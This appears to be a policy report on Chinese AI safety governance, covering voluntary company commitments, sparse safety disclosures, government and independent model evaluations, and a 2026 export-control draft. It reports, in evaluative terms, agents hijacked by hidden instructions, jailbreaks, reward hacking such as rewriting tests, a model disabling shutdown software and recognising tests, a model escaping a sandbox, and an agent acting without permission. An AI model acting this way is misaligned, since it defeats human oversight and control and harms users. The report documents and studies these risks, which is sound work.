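Suppose an accounting firm uses an office agent that a start-up built on a large developer's model. An employee asks it to remove duplicate invoices from a client's online storage. The agent mistakes corrected invoices for duplicates and deletes three years of records. The client has never dealt with the start-up or the model's developer.

Officials probably did not test the agent for this before it went on sale. If the developer also offers the model as a public chatbot, the CAC has checked its answers. The start-up's product gives the public no way to share opinions, so the start-up may not have had to complete a generative AI filing. The May policy classes office work as a lower-risk use, for which self-assessment is enough. No binding standard specifies what that assessment must cover.

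An accounting firm that installs an AI agent decides what the agent may do. A careful firm might let it read a client's files but not delete them. TC260's July guideline is meant for organisations that install agents, but a firm faces no penalty under it for giving the agent full access to save time.

When the agent deleted the records, the employee was the user and so had the final say under the May policy. But the employee had authorised the agent to delete duplicates, and the agent stayed within that permission while getting the facts wrong, so a rule against exceeding authorisation does not clearly cover the mistake. The client owned the records, but the policy gives the final say only to users.

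The start-up is best placed to detect the error, since it could program the agent to pause after an unusual number of deletions. Recovery depends on a backup, which the client, the accounting firm or the storage company might keep. Engineers can build much of this already. Researchers at Tianjin University have designed a system that detects an agent's failures, guides it through repairs and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. In tests, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The May policy calls for all these abilities but does not specify which company must provide them.

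If the invoices contain personal information, China's data protection laws apply as they would to any other data loss. Neither the May policy nor TC260's voluntary guidance creates a binding duty to report the agent's failure itself to the CAC. The NDRC's promised rules on disclosing incidents might fill this gap if they became binding.

The client would probably claim first against the accounting firm, with which it has a contract. The firm could blame the start-up, and the start-up could point to its user agreement or to a flaw in the developer's model. Under the Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026, a judge would consider how autonomous the agent was and what precautions each company took. If a company withheld the agent's logs without good reason, the judge might infer that they would hurt its case. The client could win compensation, but every similar accident would need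 its own lawsuit to divide the blame.

If a hospital lost patients' records in the same way, the May policy would allow for compulsory tests and recalls in its sector, once regulators decide which uses need them. For the accounting firm, the mandatory standard could prevent the most obvious failure by requiring every agent to ask a person before deleting anything it cannot restore. The drafters would still have to decide whether the model's developer or the start-up must build in that check, and whether the person who answers the agent must own the records.

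## The safety commitments of December 2024 and what firms did next

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously and let outsiders see more of their work. The chatbot rules did not require most of this, and the mandatory standard on AI agents will probably not take effect before 2028. Developers have therefore mostly been free to decide how much to do about the dangers of frontier models. Since 2024 several of them have announced new safety teams or release policies, but they have published very few test results.

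### What the companies promised

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched the commitments. It works closely with CAICT, the think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), so the state was involved in promises that formally came from industry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* names eight of the signatories: the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and the older AI company iFlytek. ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot are not among those eight, but they may also have signed.

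In Concordia AI's summary, each company agreed to:

- give resources to a dedicated safety team
- test its systems rigorously, for example by having people attack them to find weaknesses (red teaming)
- strengthen data security
- secure the software and hardware that its AI runs on
- become more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

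A company could meet all of these commitments and still release a dangerous model, because the summary lists no test result that would stop a release. The company also decides how large its safety team is and which tests to run.

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe dangerous AI abilities and the safeguards each one requires. CAICT wanted the answers so it could collect good practices. Concordia AI took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious, but companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments, and neither CAICT nor AIIA appears to publish which companies have kept them.

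CAICT could check some of the answers against its own tests. In July 2025 it published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, as AI Safety in China reported.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are stricter about releases than the Chinese commitments of December 2024. Their signatories promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below it. Three Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed them. The Seoul and Chinese texts both ask for transparency and safety research, and both are voluntary. A company can also go back on a written threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind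 and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Institutes between the state and the companies

The China AI Safety and Development Association gives China a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its founders announced it in February 2025 at an event beside the AI summit in Paris. Concordia AI lists eight founding members, none of them a commercial developer:

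| Type | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Think tanks under MIIT | CAICT, the China Center for Information Industry Development |

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) draw on dozens of interviews and find that the Association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand test results from DeepSeek or stop Alibaba from releasing a model. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear. Its network structure suits the government because officials do not have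 to choose one institute over the others.

The Association's influence depends more on its people than on its powers. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, advises the State Council. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Singer and colleagues think several of the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably backed the Association mainly to gain a place in global discussions. They were surprised that the China Center for Information Industry Development is a member, since it has little connection to AI. It may handle administration or represent industrial development among the safety specialists.

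One member has gone further than the December 2024 commitments on thresholds. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and society-wide risks. For cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, it sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark unacceptable outcomes.

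A developer whose model stays below the yellow line can release it and keep monitoring it. If the model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. For example, if tests placed a new model between the two lines for cyberattack risk, the company might let vetted security firms use it for some months before offering it to everyone.

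Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the lines to Chinese and foreign models in a technical report published the same month. Concordia AI evaluates models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform and launched a second version in July 2026, according to AI Safety in China. But neither organisation decides when Alibaba or DeepSeek releases a model. The lines would restrain those companies only if the companies adopted them as policy, and neither company had published such a policy by June 2026.

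### How little companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results at or before launch, when they would most help someone deciding whether to use the model. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

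SemiAnalysis's counting method makes the share look lower. It accepted a figure or a substantive finding on topics such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous abilities, but rejected general statements that a company had trained its model safely. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that it also did not apply a main model's result to other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, the other seven would count as having no result. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

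Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. The count is still relevant to the 2024 promise of transparency, since outsiders cannot check private tests. But it also covers nearly four years before the commitments, so it cannot show whether signatories began to publish more after making them.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, looks at a wider range of practices. For its latest index, the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. They included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. The three Chinese companies received these grades:

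| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Overall | D- | D- | F |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's grade did not change. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI and Mistral, both from outside China, also failed. The reviewers concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem.

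None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that explains which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. This is a particular failing for Z.ai, which, as a Seoul signatory, had promised to publish one by February 2025. Z.ai and Alibaba received slightly higher grades than DeepSeek in this area because they have dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments Chinese companies had signed as "generic and used only as a reference".

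The Future of Life Institute also found some better practices. Z.ai was more open than its Chinese peers and was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. It had some ways to respond to incidents and to reduce risks when its own staff used its models. Alibaba disclosed more than the others about its models' tendency to misbehave. Reviewers thought Alibaba responded properly when one of its systems acted as an agent without permission.

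The grades are based on public evidence, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing loses marks. This may disadvantage Chinese companies, because a Chinese developer sends its chatbot assessment to the CAC and has no duty to publish it. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. However, the CAC's assessment has no test for help with weapons or for deception, so the F grades for risk assessment would probably not have changed much even if reviewers had seen all of those files. The index leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Moonshot, and its evidence ends before the measures that several companies took in the second half of 2026.

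### DeepSeek's account of its own testing

In a public document on how it trains its models, DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and red teaming and is developing internal systems to manage risk. It uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and combines automatic filters with human review to correct problems in the data. It also admits that its models can produce false information and that it cannot fully prevent this. Arab48 points out that this description is not a test result for a particular model, which is what SemiAnalysis was looking for.

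In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 as an open-weight model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have done them privately. It said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that a company could cross a dangerous threshold without noticing, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

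DeepSeek has since worked on at least one frontier problem. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported on how the company reduces reward hacking by agents, where they exploit a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. A programming agent might, for example, rewrite the test that its code was supposed to pass. An agent that learns to cheat in training is also harder to trust in safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a tracker from the American start-up Gray Swan placed open-weight models from two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, among the worst for reward hacking.

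### Slower releases and limits on hacking

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, as AI Safety in China reported on 10 September 2026. A staged release lets a developer watch how a limited group uses a model before giving everyone access. Z.ai had reason to be careful with GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, because the previous version, GLM-5.2, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026).

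Moonshot also left a gap between launching Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026, and publishing its weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the model's cyber abilities, as their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records. Eleven days is enough time for a preliminary assessment, but not to retrain a large model if the testers find a serious problem.

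In October 2026 Moonshot introduced limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks (AI Safety in China, 29 October). A company can enforce such limits on its own service by refusing requests, watching for suspicious use and closing accounts. It has much less control over a copy of the weights on someone else's computer, so limits and staged releases protect the public best while the company holds the only copy. For a company that intends to publish the weights, the most important decision is whether any test result would make it cancel publication.

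### ByteDance's two safety departments

ByteDance set up two departments with safety duties in 2026. The first, which TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described in August, works mostly on data. It grew out of a global data team from 2023, and it collects, generates, cleans and checks data for ByteDance's models. Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, leads it.

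The other department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, deals directly with frontier risks. Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, announced it in an internal email that Chinese media reported on 13 October. Yan Lin leads the department and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the department will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and safeguards, and monitor risks from agents and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It took over Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models.

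Seed plans to begin by hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. It also promised the safety team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The computing power could matter more than the number of staff, because testing large models thoroughly takes a lot of it.

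Chinese media called Seed the first frontier laboratory in the country to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Z.ai and Alibaba already had safety teams, so the claim depends on the department's independence within the laboratory. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chinese developers had mostly placed this work inside their general compliance systems. Compliance officers check products against existing rules, whereas researchers inside Seed can study a danger while the model is still in training and before any regulator has written a rule about it.

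The reports do not mention Yan having the power to stop a release. If his department found that a model gave useful help with a pathogen, Wu would presumably have to choose between the department's advice and the wishes of the teams that built the model. ByteDance has promised to work with outside evaluators, who could make such a choice more visible if the company let them publish their findings.

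### Why companies act before a rule requires it

Companies had good reason to expect new rules in 2026. RANE reported in July that officials had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, including open-weight ones. According to Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, the draft rules that followed on 16 October would ban exports of AI that is very good at cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Companies would have to test their models for these abilities to know whether the ban applied.

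The dates only partly fit this explanation. AI Safety in China covered Moonshot's limits on cyberattacks 13 days after the draft came out, but Seed's department and the staged release of GLM-5.3 came before the draft. Both companies could have acted on the earlier meetings, though no source connects those meetings to what they did. The index's reviewers offer broader support for regulation as a motive, since they thought the Chinese companies' grades mainly reflected the rules around them. They called it "complete passivity" to leave the question of extreme risks to the government. If the reviewers are right, binding rules would change these companies' behaviour much more than further promises.

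ByteDance's Seed team gave a commercial reason for working on safety, writing in a recruitment post that safety and alignment had become core capabilities that determine whether a company can deploy models at scale. This makes sense for agents, because a bank is unlikely to give an agent access to its accounts if the agent might exceed its instructions. But a company has less commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who are not its customers.

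Foreign customers could add to this pressure, but there is little evidence that they have. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that businesses that host open-weight models themselves want to know that the models behave reasonably by default. This gives customers a reason to ask for test results, and Chinese companies have published few. Seed's jobs in California show that ByteDance wants American researchers, but not that it is responding to American customers.

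Reputation helps explain why companies announce safety measures publicly. A recruitment post can attract researchers, and signing a joint commitment takes little effort and pleases a ministry's think tank. Silence about safety can also hurt companies abroad. Transformer argued, for example, that DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing strengthened the case for American controls on chip exports. Yet neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. So far, concern for their reputation has led companies to make promises more often than to publish results that might embarrass them.

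Some company researchers care about AI safety for its own sake. In January 2025, scientists at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a method in which a debate between two strong models helps a weaker model learn to supervise a stronger one, Concordia AI reports. In March, a researcher at Xiaohongshu, the company behind Rednote, worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on ways for people to judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. No Chinese rule requires such research, though publishing it also helps a scientist's career. Researchers who found a danger in their own company's model would find it harder to make that known, since Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published no policy to protect employees who report dangers.

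## Safety tests of Chinese models

Chinese developers publish so few safety results that most of the public evidence about their models comes from other people's tests. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. The research group Concordia AI, government institutes in the United States and Britain, and CAICT, the think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), have all tested Chinese models. Their results show which dangers the models handle badly, and readers can compare these with the dangers that Chinese rules cover, though none of these groups set out to measure whether China's division of duties works.

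### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to compare models from 15 leading developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the first results, calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

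The platform gives models a capability score and a safety score. The capability score measures dangerous knowledge and skills, such as exploiting a software flaw or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol. The safety score measures how well a model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, Concordia AI also tests honesty, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

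A risk index combines the two scores, so a very capable model can have a low index if its safeguards are strong. A simplified index, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, shows how this can work when both scores run from 0 to 100:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90 would have a risk of 8, while one with a capability of 50 and a safety score of 40 would have a risk of 30. If the first model's safety score fell from 90 to 80, its risk would double to 16. On such an index, the same small drop in safety score raises risk by a larger percentage for models with higher safety scores.

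The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index of any model had risen by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

Most developers' safeguards were weak. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 40 per cent of the models refused more than four-fifths, and 35 per cent refused fewer than half. On a test of 31 jailbreak methods, 40 per cent of the models scored above 80 out of 100. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall but scored notably lower on biological risks.

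By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the May report announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Chinese rules have a similar gap. They require companies to train chatbots to refuse forbidden requests, but no binding rule requires testing whether a model accepts human control. The findings cover developers worldwide, though, so Chinese rules cannot be the whole explanation. Engineers everywhere have had more practice training models to refuse requests than training them to be honest when nobody is checking.

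On 12 August 2026, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Less than a month earlier, it had launched version 2.0 of the platform that produces the indices. A new version can change the scores of unchanged models, so the size of the jump means little unless Concordia AI also rescored older models with the new method. The claim that risk rose is more believable, because government testers found large gains in cyber ability between two Chinese models released a month apart that summer.

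Concordia AI wants developers and governments to take frontier risks more seriously, so rising risk indices support its message. But it has no obvious reason to flatter American companies, and its first report found that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas. Crossing Concordia AI's threshold has no legal effect on a company.

### The American tests of DeepSeek

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

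DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than leading American models. In a simulated workplace, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the American ones. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

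The Trump administration had a political interest in these results. Its AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for security flaws and foreign influence in them. When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's choice of tests could favour American models, and outsiders cannot repeat its private tests. But a slightly unfair choice of questions would not explain a gap as large as the one between 94 and 8 per cent.

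CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025 (CAISI, 2025). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to compare models that have taken different tests. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's probability of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 per cent when ability and difficulty are equal. On the scale in CAISI's charts, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91 per cent of the time.

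### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the fullest account of a Chinese model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. Z.ai had reported no results for cyber abilities, agent security or safeguards.

CAISI first sent the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. The testers then gave it ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

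GLM-5.2 could therefore recognise an openly malicious request but did not object to similar work presented as a technical task. China's chatbot standard assesses only a model's answers, so it would not reveal this weakness.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the 31 public attacks it tried succeeded. When software searched for new attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. These results are encouraging compared with DeepSeek's a year earlier, although the companies are different and CAISI may have changed the test.

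CAISI's safeguard tests put Chinese models at a disadvantage. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that the public versions have, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without added filters, as a company that hosts the model itself might do. Z.ai's own service could be safer. The test is still relevant for open-weight models, because a criminal can download the weights too. It may even understate the danger, since the criminal can also remove the model's training to refuse.

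CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives more detail on cyberattacks. In one exercise, a model has to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI reported these results:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
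| Score for turning known flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so six and seven times. On 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of a target, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

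The exercise was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and setting off an alarm had no consequences. PACEbench, a test from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, includes real defences, and none of the seven frontier models in its first trial got past them, AI Safety in China reports. That trial took place in 2025, before Kimi K3 existed.

In August, Kimi K3 also got around the restrictions of a UK AISI testing sandbox, according to The Straits Times.

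UK AISI's involvement makes a purely American bias less likely, although Britain is an American ally with its own security interests. In the cyber tests, the two institutes rated American models as more dangerous in attacks than Chinese ones when the models' filters were off. A tester that only wanted to alarm people about China would be unlikely to publish that result.

### How the Chinese state tests models

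CAICT has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. It works with the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) to recruit companies, which can decline to take part if they expect to do badly. According to ChinAI, companies could register for tests in the 2026 round in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests covered products including programming models, platforms for developing models, AI smartphones and agents.

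In 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source programming models and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. AI Safety in China reports that the models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks.

CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, and CAISI, an office of the US government, both found that Chinese models would help with cyberattacks. CAICT had no reason to exaggerate the problem. According to ChinAI, most of the results in CAICT's report were anonymous, which spared the companies some embarrassment but means that customers often can't tell which models are risky.

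CAICT also found that Chinese safety benchmarks use similar methods to foreign ones but focus more on domestic laws, policies and values and less on frontier risks and malicious intent. CAICT has since added deception and loss of control to its own benchmark, so the difference may be shrinking.

A second state benchmark may not shrink it much further. In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, invited companies and experts to help build one. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the chatbot standard. The centre probably means to measure the same risks more uniformly, especially as it wants the platform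 to help companies comply. If so, the benchmark would have no separate test for help with weapons or for loss of control.

A common benchmark would still be better than the current self-assessment, in which each company writes its own questions. But companies are again helping to design a test they will take.

A bad result has very different consequences depending on who runs the test:

| Test | What the public learns | What happens after a bad result |
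|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) chatbot filing | The names of services that pass | The CAC can refuse approval |
| CAICT's evaluations | Certificates and results, often anonymous | No automatic legal penalty |
| Benchmark under MIIT | Nothing yet | No announced legal effect |

The CAC could use a bad CAICT result as a reason to inspect a company, but it is not obliged to. Companies' own published results do not make up for this. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

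### Independent testers and company papers

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an unusual independent test of a domestic model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test included 34 evaluations of the model's behaviour as an agent. The model did better than earlier V4 versions on several of them, but it sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down. It did this much less often when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

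Fangcun took no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek, and used the same public connection as any customer. This made it more independent than an agency that a company hires for its self-assessment, but it could test the model only after DeepSeek released it.

Companies reveal some problems in their own technical papers. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found that Chinese papers describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed and sometimes crashed the company's own systems. None reports an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in someone else's systems. Such incidents may not have happened, or companies may have kept them quiet. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

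Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list and said future findings would appear in state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even companies that want to publish need the government's consent. Regulators may therefore know more about Chinese models than these public tests show, but outsiders cannot tell how much more.

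### Is regulation the cause?

A simple comparison of Chinese and American models cannot answer this question, because the models differ in ability. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. A weaker model can do less damage even if its safeguards are poor. Kimi K3 was a less dangerous attacker than the best American models mainly because it was less skilled, not because of its developer's safety work or the CAC's rules.

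Money and computing power matter too. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was US$105 million, according to CAISI, so it has far less to spend on safety research than the largest technology companies. A joint congressional report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a developer could copy an American model's skills without copying its safeguards. The committee wants the government to support American open-weight models, which gives it a reason to stress the risks of Chinese ones. China has called American accusations of AI theft groundless.

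Differences between companies in the same country are more informative. In the Risk Monitor's first report, cyber, biological and chemical risk peaked early and then improved for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, while biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models, even though all four companies are subject to the same Chinese rules. In the United States, the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok. National rules cannot explain these differences, so the companies' own choices must matter a great deal.

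Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The American company xAI and the French company Mistral ignored the institute's survey, as did Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Chinese regulation probably does change models in the areas where officials test them. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models, although Chinese training data could explain part of the difference. China has hardly any regulation of dangerous abilities whose effect could be measured. The law professor Zhang Linghan said in an interview cited by ChinAI that China does not require regular red teaming of frontier models. It relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and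 timely reporting to the government".

A better comparison would hold the model constant by putting the same questions to its downloaded weights and to the approved chatbot that runs on it in China. This would show how much the service's filters add, but not how far the rules had already shaped the model's training. Researchers could also measure hijacking and unauthorised actions before and after the mandatory standard on AI agents takes effect, in Chinese agents and in foreign ones that do not have to follow it. They would need to begin before companies start adapting their products to the draft standard.

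## The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a list that would sort AI models by capability, but only for exports. None of China's binding rules does this. Their Announcement 48 covers 23 AI technologies, along with 17 in biomedicine and solar power. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda, the ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17 AI technologies. The ministries also told companies to register exports of everything on the list from 16 October.

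The proposal would extend a catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports that MOFCOM has revised since 2001. The Straits Times reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. Recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, whose production China dominates, according to ChinaTalk (2026). Officials had been talking with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June about limits on advanced models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

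The comment period closed on 15 November, and there was no sign by early December that the ministries had adopted a final list. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) appeared on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. Both articles still describe a proposal, but the law firms may have written them before comments closed.

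### Which frontier models would need a licence

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export

Core technology includes the model's weights, source code and architecture, and methods that make it cheaper to train or run. A company could therefore need a licence to send even one of these abroad.

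The first test uses the same threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a later Californian law. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to meet it. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The second test already covers four Chinese models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The first two tests give different results because many Chinese developers build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute like this:

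operations = 6 × parameters in use at one time × pieces of text in training

One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion at a time, as the "A95B" in its name indicates. Alibaba would have to train it on roughly 175 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) to reach 10^26 operations, compared with about 7 trillion if the model used all its parameters every time. The parameter test therefore suits Chinese models better than the operations test, but a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

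The third test is the least clear. A model could qualify through its overall performance, specialised abilities, number of uses worldwide, safety, training efficiency or "others". The ministries would rely on public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but they have not named any.

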